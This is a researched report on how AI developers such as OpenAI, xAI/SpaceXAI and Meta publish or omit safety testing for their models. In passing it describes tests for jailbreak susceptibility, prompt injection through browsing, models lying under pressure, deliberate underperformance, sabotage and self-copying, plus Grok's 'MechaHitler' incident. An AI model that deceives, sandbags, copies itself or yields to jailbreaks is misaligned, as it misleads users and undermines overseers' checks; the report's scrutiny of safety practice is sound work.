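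On August 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, and that both companies eased their external safeguards for the tests. VentureBeat reported that models that reason at length before answering, such as o3, resisted attempts to get around their safety training, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were susceptible to misuse. This was a more serious examination than SplxAI's, but it was done by a competitor and published 135 days after GPT-4.1's release.

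### How a smaller release can change the risk

OpenAI's argument about the frontier works well for a model's abilities. If a stronger model with a full report can't help a novice make a pathogen, a weaker one from the same company almost certainly can't either. But the argument works badly for behaviour, because a model can respond badly to instructions or training whether or not it is the most capable on the market. SplxAI and Evans found faults of this kind in GPT-4.1.

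Tools can add dangers even if the underlying model stays the same. For example, web access exposed Deep Research to prompt injection and let it assemble personal details scattered across many sites, so OpenAI ran extra tests on the risks of browsing.

GPT-4.1 could take in up to a million tokens (word fragments) at once, enough for a large collection of documents or a lot of code. A longer input leaves more room for a hidden instruction, and it lets a malicious user submit a whole software project for the model to search for weaknesses. OpenAI might have found that neither risk was significant for this model, but even that finding would have been useful to publish.

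A lower price mainly affects how many attempts people can afford. GPT-4.1 cost 26% less than GPT-4o for medium-sized queries, and nano cost only 10 cents per million input tokens. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a later model, the UK AI Security Institute ran simulated cyberattacks with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt and found that performance kept improving up to that limit. Irregular, a security company, found that the average cost of a success on its long attack scenarios was 2.7 times lower with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4. An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore get more out of a cheaper model, even if its best possible score is no higher.

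### GPT-5.5 Pro and other variants

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, together with GPT-5.5 Pro. Both use the same underlying model, but Pro uses more computing on each question by working on it in parallel. OpenAI generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro and tests Pro separately only where it thinks the Pro setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. In 2025, it similarly did not repeat its safety evaluations for the Pro setting of GPT-5.

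The GPT-5.5 card shows where the company drew the line:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry knowledge | 32.32% | 39.26% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge (expert baseline 80%) | Below the baseline | 81.67% |
| Attacks on real web applications | Slightly above earlier models | Slightly above earlier models |
| Professional hacking challenges | Too easy to be informative | Not run |
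| Attacks on simulated networks | 93.33% of scenarios passed | No result listed |

The tacit knowledge test measures whether a model can answer as well as human experts. GPT-5.5 scored below the experts and Pro scored above them, so a reader who used GPT-5.5's result as a proxy for Pro's would have wrongly concluded that Pro could not match the experts.

The biochemistry result is less clear. OpenAI had decided in advance that a jump of 30% between models would call for further investigation. It measures the jump in percentage points, so Pro's gain of 8.29 points over GPT-5.4 Thinking was far below the threshold, but the gain was about 27% of the older score. The threshold also applies only to a model's gain over its predecessor, so three successive releases could each gain 20 points without reaching it. OpenAI's comparisons with human experts provide some protection against such a gradual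 rise.

Pro may still have had adequate safeguards at launch, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in both biology and cybersecurity and had the safeguards for that level in place. To check that GPT-5.5 was below the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI also used very large amounts of computing to have it look for flaws in widely used software. That test partly answers the worry about Pro, but the card includes outside testers' results only for GPT-5.5, with no separate figures for Pro.

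In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi wrote that testing GPT-5.5 Pro only where it mattered was fine in most cases. He objected that OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.4 Thinking and left GPT-5.4 Pro off the charts. Without that comparison, readers can't separate the improvement in the model from the effect of the extra computing.

OpenAI also spreads information about a model over several documents. It refers readers to the GPT-5 card for GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, and to the GPT-5.3-Codex card for much of its thinking on cyberattackers. This avoids repetition, but readers have to work out which parts of the older cards still apply. Short additions can work well when they are prompt and specific. OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card on April 24, the day after launch, to describe the API safeguards in detail. The February 2025 note on Deep Research was also prompt, but it gave a rating without any results.

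OpenAI has given other variants more attention. It published a separate card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a lighter model, on May 5, 2026. OpenAI reported that the model scored lower than the previous Instant model on handling prompts about gore and sexual content, and that the drops were statistically significant. A company could miss such changes, or leave them unpublished, if it assumed that a point release behaves like the version before it.

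OpenAI published a single card for GPT-5.6 that covered the flagship, Sol, and the cheaper Terra and Luna, with safeguards adapted to each. The preview card showed how performance changed with the amount of thinking a model did, instead of giving a single score. This deals with the problem of Pro better, because readers can see whether extra computing makes a large difference.

### How much to publish about a minor release

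One argument for proportionate reporting is that staff time is limited. A company that ran every test on every update would have fewer people to examine the models most likely to be dangerous, and it might delay a fix that makes a product safer. Readers would also find it harder to notice a worrying result among ten nearly identical reports.

But a company has an obvious interest in calling a release minor. Jurinčić pointed out that OpenAI kept comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o in its marketing, and he expected many businesses to upgrade to it. OpenAI was in effect selling the model as a successor while describing it as a lesser release when asked about safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, raised a related objection to the new framework, which no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He wrote that people could reasonably disagree about whether those tests were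 needed, but that OpenAI should have been clearer that it was dropping a commitment.

The argument for proportionate reporting justifies a short report much better than it justifies no report. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI could have used a page or two to name the earlier model whose results it was relying on, list the tests it had repeated, and warn that instructions written for GPT-4o might not work on the new model. Legislators face a similar decision about how much a developer can modify a model before it counts as a new one.

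## xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral: reports that are absent, brief or changing

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and took up to six weeks to publish one. Grok 4 was the company's flagship, so xAI could not argue, as OpenAI had about GPT-4.1, that the model was too minor to need a report. Its later cards have come out faster, though the newest ones are largely about what the models do well. Meta, the owner of Facebook, published far more about its 2026 flagship than about its 2025 one. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in China, and Mistral in France, published almost nothing about dangerous capabilities in the models that the Future of Life Institute examined in June 2026.

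### Grok 4 and the late framework

Musk launched Grok 4 in an hour-long demonstration on July 9, 2025, a day after the Grok chatbot posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reports that nobody mentioned the incident during the demonstration. Earlier that day, however, Musk had said that the chatbot was "too eager to please" and that the company would fix it.

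A later post from the Grok account blamed some of the chatbot's standing instructions. Willison (2025) noted that these were missing from the set xAI had published. He also relayed fellow developer Ian Bicking's point that a small change of instructions can't push other companies' models into this kind of behaviour. Anyone considering building on Grok 4 had good reason to ask whether the new model shared this weakness, but xAI had no model card to give them.

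xAI had still not published a card for Grok 4 eight days after the launch, when *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) contrasted the omission with Musk's long-standing warnings about AI. Safety researchers elsewhere also criticised xAI in public, among them Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called the release reckless. Both worked for competitors, and OpenAI had itself skipped a card for GPT-4.1 three months earlier, but anyone could confirm that Grok 4 had no card.

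xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the label "last updated: August 20, 2025", which is 42 days after the launch. xAI may have posted an earlier version, so the reporting lag was somewhere between 8 and 42 days.

xAI also missed the Seoul deadline of February 2025 for publishing a safety framework. It published a draft that month and promised a final version within three months, but did not produce it until August. When Grok 4 came out, the company therefore had no finished policy against which to judge it.

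The Grok 4 card covers a fairly narrow set of tests. According to a December 2025 evidence sheet from the Future of Life Institute, xAI used public benchmarks to measure the model's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons and its hacking ability. It also tested whether the model lies under pressure, flatters users or manipulates people. It did not report on the model's ability to do AI research and did not assign the model a risk level.

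*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the August framework does very little to reduce risk. A commenter objects more specifically that a model's tendency to lie under pressure has almost nothing to do with the risk that it will pursue its own aims. If so, the honesty test in xAI's cards is a poor guide to whether people could lose control of a model.

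xAI soon had trouble keeping to the framework. It released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, shortly after publishing the policy, and company documents show that the release violated the policy's terms, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. AI Lab Watch, a watchdog project, had spotted the violation. It could do so only because xAI had by then published its policy.

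### What the Grok 4.1 card tests and omits

xAI dated the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) November 17, 2025, when the model was already available in its web and mobile apps. The company described its testing as "largely similar" to that for Grok 4. It measured three kinds of behaviour: how open the model is to abuse, whether it has worrying tendencies such as deception, and how much it knows that could serve both legitimate research and an attack.

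The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarises what each company disclosed about one flagship model. For Grok 4.1, it lists tests of general biology, faulty laboratory protocols, scientific papers, genetic cloning and hazardous chemistry. xAI ran the dual-use tests with the safeguards removed. Grok 4.1 did about as well as Grok 4 in biology and was well below human professionals in hacking. It scored worse than Grok 4 on deception and manipulation.

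As with Grok 4, the card does not cover AI research and assigns no risk level. It shows that deception increased, but without a risk level, readers can't tell how much more it would have had to increase for xAI to delay the release. The institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment.

The institute collected evidence until June 3, 2026, when Grok 4.1 was no longer xAI's newest model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, assesses weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. It follows xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company issued on December 31. The June sheets are therefore slightly outdated on xAI, though the newer card's introduction does not list AI research among the dangerous capabilities.

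### Grok 4.5 and 4.6

In 2026 xAI began doing business as SpaceXAI. It released Grok 4.5 on July 8, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the model more as a tool for coding and office tasks than as a consumer chatbot. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated July 14, six days after the release. Grok 4.6 and its card both came out on August 12. It is unclear whether a card accompanied Grok 4.7.

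SpaceXAI changed both cards soon after publishing them. The first version of the Grok 4.5 card compared three models on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Grok 4.5 came first with 80.4%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 0.0% because it refused the tasks. On July 20, SpaceXAI replaced the zero with 78.1%, a score from tests without safeguards, and added two stronger models. Grok 4.5's score stayed the same, but it now ranked third out of six.

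The July 20 revision also seems to have introduced a mistake. It changed Grok 4.5's score on a web research test from 85.3% to 38.4%, and Opus 4.8's from 84.8% to 40.7%. The new figures match the two models' scores on an unrelated test in the same card. SpaceXAI probably copied the wrong numbers, because its card for the next model again gives Grok 4.5's score as 85.3%. The error doesn't affect safety, but the revised card does not open with a list of changes, so readers would have had to compare the two versions to find it.

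SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has a change log. The entry for August 17 records corrections to the results for hacking requests, self-harm and honesty, among others. It doesn't give the old figures, so someone who read only the corrected card can't tell how large the errors were.

The card's main purpose, SpaceXAI writes, is to detail what the model can do. It has 21 pages on coding, office work, engineering, research and search, followed by 11 on safety. The safety results are specific, and several are worse than those for Grok 4.5:

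| Failure rate (lower is better) | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave in to standard jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Gave in to StrongREJECT, another set of jailbreaks | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Complied with hacking requests it should refuse | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Mishandled conversations about self-harm | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Lied when pressured | 0.67% | 1.90% |

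The rates are low, and SpaceXAI deserves credit for publishing the unfavourable ones. But it sums up the refusal tests by saying Grok 4.6 "generally refuses more reliably", and it doesn't explain why the model got worse at resisting StrongREJECT. The Grok 4.6 card also omits a test of political and factual bias, on which Grok 4.5 had a bias rate of 20.4%.

The Grok 4.6 card has a section on AI research, which the Grok 4.1 card lacked, but SpaceXAI presents the ability as a selling point. The company asked an early checkpoint of Grok 4.6 to make its own chat service run faster. In five hours the model tried 297 changes and proposed seven sets of them, three of which SpaceXAI now uses. The gains were small, at 1.5% and 3.1% for two stages of processing. OpenAI and Google test the same ability as a possible danger, because a model that speeds up its own development could leave people less time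 to notice problems. Both companies set a threshold for it, but the Grok 4.6 card doesn't include one.

SpaceXAI found that Grok 4.6 was below the biology thresholds in its framework. It also gave unnamed outside testers an unrestricted version, and wrote that they confirmed its results on hacking. A separate SpaceXAI post presents a biology evaluation by LatchBio, which published its methods and scores. In that post, SpaceXAI rates the danger of refusing legitimate biological work as highly as the danger of helping an attacker. This matters for interpreting its refusal figures, because a developer that holds this view will accept more risk of misuse to avoid turning scientists away.

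### Meta, from Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with open weights, so anyone could download, run or modify the model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta wrote in the model card that experts had helped it test whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack. Meta did not describe the tests, their scope or the level of risk it had found. It named the cybersecurity abilities it had examined, such as automating attacks and exploiting security holes. The card did not cover AI research or whether the model might deceive its users.

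This is thin for any flagship model, and the missing results mattered more because the weights were open. Once people have downloaded the files, a company can't switch the model off as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

Meta's *Safety and Preparedness Report* for Muse Spark, a model it released in April 2026, is a different kind of document. The Future of Life Institute cites material from as far in as page 70. Meta gave the model a risk level in each of three areas:

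| Area | Meta's conclusion for Muse Spark | What Meta tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High without safeguards, moderate or lower with them | Scientific knowledge, fixing failed experiments, carrying out scientific tasks with software tools |
| Cybersecurity | Moderate | Hacking challenges, social engineering, refusals, tendency to write insecure code |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | AI research, deliberate underperformance in tests, sabotage, attempts by the model to copy itself elsewhere |

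The first row is the most significant. Meta wrote that it could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to an attack. This is an unwelcome admission for a company to make about its own product, and it lets outsiders rightly ask whether the safeguards work.

Meta also explained how it ran the tests. It used a version of the model trained not to refuse, gave the model up to 30 attempts at some hacking challenges, and compared the results with those of other models. It ran the most sensitive tests on isolated computers without outside tools, so it called those results a lower bound. It released the same version it had tested. Meta published almost none of this information for Llama 4.

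However, the institute found no separate assessment of manipulation, and no trial comparing how well people perform dangerous tasks with and without the model. It is unclear whether Meta has kept up this standard. Meta introduced Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, in the same week as Grok 4.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. An update like that could reasonably rely on the April report if Meta states what has changed.

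### DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral

The Future of Life Institute's June 2026 evidence sheets record few safety tests for xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute looked for tests covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment and manipulation. The entry in every category is "not mentioned" for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3.

Z.ai's GLM-5 has slightly more safety documentation. The sheets record that Z.ai released the same version that went through its final safety evaluations, but gave no details of those evaluations. The GLM-5 technical report presents a score of 43.2% on CyberGym as evidence of the model's skill, whereas SpaceXAI used the test to measure the danger from Grok. The score is useful to a security researcher, but it isn't a risk assessment, because Z.ai didn't discuss what an attacker could do with the model.

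The institute's December 2025 sheets on DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max were almost equally empty, so the June result was not an isolated lapse. The sheets don't cover newer models, such as GLM-5.2, which SpaceXAI used as a comparison in July 2026. The newer models may be better documented.

"Not mentioned" describes only what a company published, and any of the four may have run tests without publishing the results. The institute tried to fill such gaps with a survey, which Z.ai answered. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports. The index also describes Alibaba as more open than its peers about misalignment, which seems inconsistent with the blank entry for Qwen 3.5 Max and suggests that the sheets miss some disclosures.

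### The case for open weights

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy a model and can add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is a risk, and that "open, independently scrutinized models" are the check on that risk.

Releasing a model openly is a good way to give researchers access. They can test it for as long as they like, remove its refusals, and repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same version. With a closed model, they depend on the developer's permission.

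But the files contain no record of what the developer tested, what it found or why it decided to release the model. Outside testing also begins after release, when it is too late to withdraw the model. Customers can add controls, but they need to know the model's faults to choose the right controls. An attacker will leave the controls out.

Mistral's argument also depends on somebody doing the scrutinising and on users hearing about the results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. All but two had a model card, and 75.2% had fields specifically about safety. Many of the safety sections only warned that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing any test or failure.

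The researchers also counted safety-related words in the cards and found no meaningful link between a model's popularity and how much its developer disclosed. Disclosure varied much more by developer. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of these words, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the cards don't refer to it.

Counting words is a crude method, since Meta did well on it even though its Llama 4 card mentioned weapons tests without describing them. But the differences between companies show that a developer can release a model's weights and also document the model. Mistral could do both, and it promised public reporting when it signed the Seoul commitments.

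### Filing with Chinese regulators

A different defence for Chinese companies is that they answer to regulators. China's binding rules on generative AI require developers to register their algorithms and carry out security assessments before deployment, according to the Future of Life Institute. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to do the assessment. It is formally voluntary, but regulators refer to it when judging whether a company has complied with the law. Penalties can include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service and removal from app stores.

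An empty evidence sheet therefore does not show that DeepSeek or Alibaba released a model without any checks. These companies face legal consequences that the White House and Seoul signatories did not face for breaking their promises. The institute cautions that the small number of voluntary commitments from Chinese firms may partly reflect this system.

A hospital in Brazil or a researcher in London who downloads the model can't read an assessment filed with a regulator. The assessment also may not cover the most severe risks. The institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses the dangers of frontier AI or defines how to assess them. A regulation in Shenzhen requires assessments of high-risk AI, but it doesn't specify which risks, and it doesn't apply to models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba because those companies are based elsewhere.

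A draft standard from Shanghai may change this. It lists the ability to help develop biological or chemical weapons, deceive people, or replicate and improve itself among a model's possible high-risk capabilities, but its detailed testing requirements cover only cyberattacks. It would also require a written report on the methods, errors and suggested improvements, which is close to what a good safety report contains. The draft is not yet in force, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

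## GPT-4o and o3: insiders' accounts of shortened testing

A safety report can list every test a company ran without showing how long the testers had. For OpenAI, much of the evidence about testing time comes from people with inside knowledge of the tests who spoke to newspapers. In 2024, some said the company had squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into one week. In 2025, others said testers had only days with o3. OpenAI acknowledged the one-week timeline and, a year later, that its testing had become faster, but it denied that the work had suffered.

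### One week for GPT-4o

The Washington Post's account, published in July 2024 and carried in full by the Sun Journal, relies on three people who knew about the tests and spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. The company's leaders had set a launch date in May, and staff were invited to a launch party before testing began. Employees complained about the schedule, but testers still had to fit the evaluations into a single week, and one of the three sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

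A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which was responsible for the tests, gave the company's side, also anonymously. He confirmed that the evaluations took one week and said this was enough to complete them, though the timing was "squeezed". He had anticipated the problem in April and agreed on a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

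The team also rehearsed the tests in the weeks before the launch. It scheduled human evaluators in different cities to start as soon as the model was ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews the results, that there would be little time to analyse them.

These preparations make the single week look less reckless. A team that has written its tests, rehearsed them and booked its experts can do far more in a week than an unprepared one. OpenAI told the OECD that outside red-teamers had also worked with earlier snapshots of GPT-4o for months. But the fallback plan protected only against dangers that the tests could reveal within the week, and rehearsing did not give the panel more time to think about the results.

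OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. She said OpenAI would allocate more time in future, and the preparedness team member similarly said, "Let's not do it again."

The employees objected that OpenAI had treated its new safety process as an afterthought. They expected GPT-4o to pass the tests, so they weren't accusing the company of releasing a model it knew to be dangerous. Jan Leike, who had led one of OpenAI's safety teams, resigned days after the launch and made a similar complaint under his own name, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

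### Days for o3, six months for GPT-4

*Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces most of Cristina Criddle's April 2025 Financial Times investigation. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told her it had become less thorough. Staff and outside groups used to have several months to evaluate new models, but had recently had just days. OpenAI was about to release o3, and some testers had less than a week for their safety checks. One person testing o3 called the rush "reckless". Semafor covered the story on April 11 in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), five days before OpenAI launched o3.

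Testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. One tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. This is the most specific argument for long tests in either investigation, because a team with one week would have missed those capabilities. They may have taken that long to find partly because GPT-4 was so new. Once testers know that a model can do something dangerous, they can check its successor for the same ability on the first day, so extra time matters most for finding abilities that nobody has thought to look for.

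Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who examined how GPT-4 might help with a cyberattack on military systems, told the Financial Times (2023) that she hadn't expected such detailed instructions. She and other testers found that the model's responses became considerably safer over those six months, and many testers thought the assessment was rigorous. The six months therefore included time to fix problems. The "days" for o3 may describe only the last round of tests. If so, the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

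The Financial Times' sources also complained about what OpenAI was testing. The company had promised to test how far its models could be misused, for example to make a virus more transmissible, by building customised versions of them. This involves fine-tuning, which means training a model further on specialised data, in this case on virology. It is expensive because the company has to hire experts, assemble the data, and set aside engineers and computing power. According to the investigation, OpenAI had done it only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini mentions a fine-tuned GPT-4o solving one biological task but gives no such results for newer models.

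OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning and that it was confident in its methods, which it had disclosed in its reports. A few days later, it published a new version of its framework, in which it said its testers should match their methods to the access an attacker is likely to have. It gave fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights it releases. The rule is defensible because an ordinary ChatGPT user can't retrain o3, but it offers less reassurance if someone steals the model.

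The other complaint was that OpenAI tested earlier checkpoints and then kept improving the models before release. Its safety reports referred to "near-final" versions. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. Outsiders can't tell who is right without results from both versions. OpenAI could settle the matter fairly easily by rerunning its automated tests on the released model and publishing both sets of scores. Meta avoided this problem with Muse Spark by releasing the version it had tested.

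### How automation shortens testing

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests and other efficiencies had reduced its testing times. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair".

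This defence may well be sound. If a biology test has 300 open-ended questions and an expert needs 20 minutes to grade each answer, grading takes 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one person. A program might grade answers to the same questions in an hour. The company could then repeat the test on every checkpoint, and it would lose no coverage if the program graded as well as the expert.

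In its 2025 framework, OpenAI distinguishes these automated "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives". For each automated test, it decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Deep dives are slower checks on whether the automated tests measure the right thing, and can include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it needs tests that keep up because it can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

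Some safety testing can't go much faster. In a laboratory study of whether a model helps novices, people have to carry out the experiments, and more computers won't make cells grow faster. Automated tests also cover only the dangers their designers thought of.

OpenAI doesn't promise a deep dive for every release. If a model's automated test scores stay below the levels OpenAI has set, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not reached the High threshold and recommend no further action. Relying on the automated tests is reasonable for a model much like its predecessor, provided somebody has recently checked those tests against expert judgement, but it is riskier for a model that works in a new way. A safety report would be more useful if it included the kind of testing done on the model and the date of the company's last deep dive.

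### What insiders' accounts can establish

Insiders can describe what companies have little reason to put in a system card. Without the Post's sources, the public might not know that employees complained about the GPT-4o schedule or that the review panel would have little time.

The accounts are strongest where OpenAI confirmed them. For GPT-4o, the only real dispute is whether one week was enough. For o3, OpenAI accepted that testing took less time and did not deny that it tested checkpoints. The claim that some testers had less than a week is weaker because it relies on the sources alone. Readers don't know what jobs the eight people held, whether they worked on the same tests, or how many of their colleagues would disagree. An outside tester with a narrow task might have five days in a process that lasts for weeks. METR, which tested o3 before release, published how long it had access,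 and a dated record like that is better evidence than an anonymous recollection.

The accounts also can't show how typical these launches were, since people unhappy with a launch are more likely to call a reporter. They don't show that OpenAI missed a danger either. That would require evidence of a serious problem in the released model that longer testing would have caught. The tester who called the o3 schedule reckless was worried about a possible catastrophe and did not claim to have found one.

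Anthropic has published better evidence that haste can make tests worse. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once required comprehensive tests every three months. In an October 2024 note on its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round three days late. It wrote that the delay let its teams draw out the model's abilities more fully and produced better evaluations. Some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk from these lapses was minimal. It then extended the interval to six months because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of more comprehensive ones. If three extra days made a noticeable difference at Anthropic, squeezing tests into a week at OpenAI could have affected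 the results too.

In 2026 some former OpenAI staff, including Murati, testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which went to trial that spring. Musk claimed that OpenAI had improperly become a for-profit business. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes Murati's concern about chief executive Sam Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". This matters for safety reviews because staff have to rely on what executives tell them has been approved, but the remark doesn't show that anyone cut a test short.

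Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, alleged more directly that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Molo asked an expert on nonprofit organisations to assume this was true, and the expert replied that a board cannot accept such conduct. This opinion about governance is not evidence that the allegation is true.

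Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also testified. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI, as TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports. xAI released Grok 4 with no safety report, so the comparison sets a low standard.

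The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The lawsuit was about OpenAI becoming a for-profit business, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the company skipped a review.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes an August Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even if the newspaper is right, other staff could have taken over the tests, so the report alone is not evidence that OpenAI now tests less.

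### Fixed dates and faster rivals

Safety tests on a finished model come at the end of development, which makes them easy to shorten. If a company plans four weeks of tests but training runs three weeks late, keeping the launch date leaves one week for testing. The company can protect the testing time by moving the launch or by keeping an older, tested version ready, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Delaying the launch is harder when a rival may release a model first. The Financial Times' sources blamed "competitive pressures" for the short tests of o3 and named Meta, Google and xAI among the rivals. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has data on how quickly such rivals overtake one another. Its Capabilities Index combines each model's results from many tests into one score.

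Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At that pace, a company that tested the world's best model for six months before release could expect the lead to change three or four times in the meantime.

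The dates around o3 fit the sources' explanation. Epoch AI's table of record-setting models gives release dates of December 17, 2024 for o1, March 31, 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and April 16 for o3. So o1 led for 104 days before Google overtook it, and OpenAI regained the lead 16 days later. The Financial Times published its investigation during those 16 days. OpenAI had an obvious reason to hurry, though the dates don't prove that Google's launch determined its schedule.

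Other counts give very different intervals, mainly because they include different models. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) is an automated report that nobody at the company checked, so its figures are only a rough guide. It counts releases by ten developers and, separately, models that took the lead on another benchmark index.

| What the series measures | Earlier figure | Later figure |
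|---|---|---|
| Time a model leads Epoch's index | About a year (GPT-4) | Median of about seven weeks since February 2024 |
| Gap between releases of any kind, ten developers | 17.4 days in 2023 | 4.3 days in 2025 |
| Gap between models that took the lead on another index (average of five) | 147.2 days at the end of 2024 | 15.8 days at the end of 2025; 28.2 days by July 2026 |

The 4.3-day figure includes many models that were never the best available, so it falls whenever companies release more cheap or specialised versions. Epoch's figure better measures the pressure on a flagship, but a company can overtake its own model, as OpenAI did when o1 passed o1-mini. Epoch's figure also depends on which release date is used. Its date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is six days after subscribers could first use the model.

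The intervals in all three series are much shorter than in 2023 or 2024, but those in the last series lengthened again in 2026, so the decline is not steady. None of the series measures testing time, because a company with several teams can test two models at once, and a company with a comfortable lead can still rush.

### If a competitor does not stop

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules for what they will do if a rival is less careful. The rules cover safeguards and delays but do not set a minimum number of days for testing.

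In its 2025 framework, OpenAI considers the possibility that another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements for that type of risk, under these conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
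- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that safeguards on one model prevent less harm when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The clause drew criticism within a day (Fortune, 2025). One problem is that OpenAI's safeguards only have to stay stronger than those of the rival it is responding to. If that rival's safeguards are very weak, OpenAI could weaken its own considerably and still meet the last condition. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. OpenAI also depends on what a rival publishes to confirm that the rival's safeguards are weaker, so a missing safety report at one company can make the decision harder at another.

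Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions outside this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the existing risk from other companies' models. OpenAI has to make a public acknowledgement only when it formally lowers its standards.

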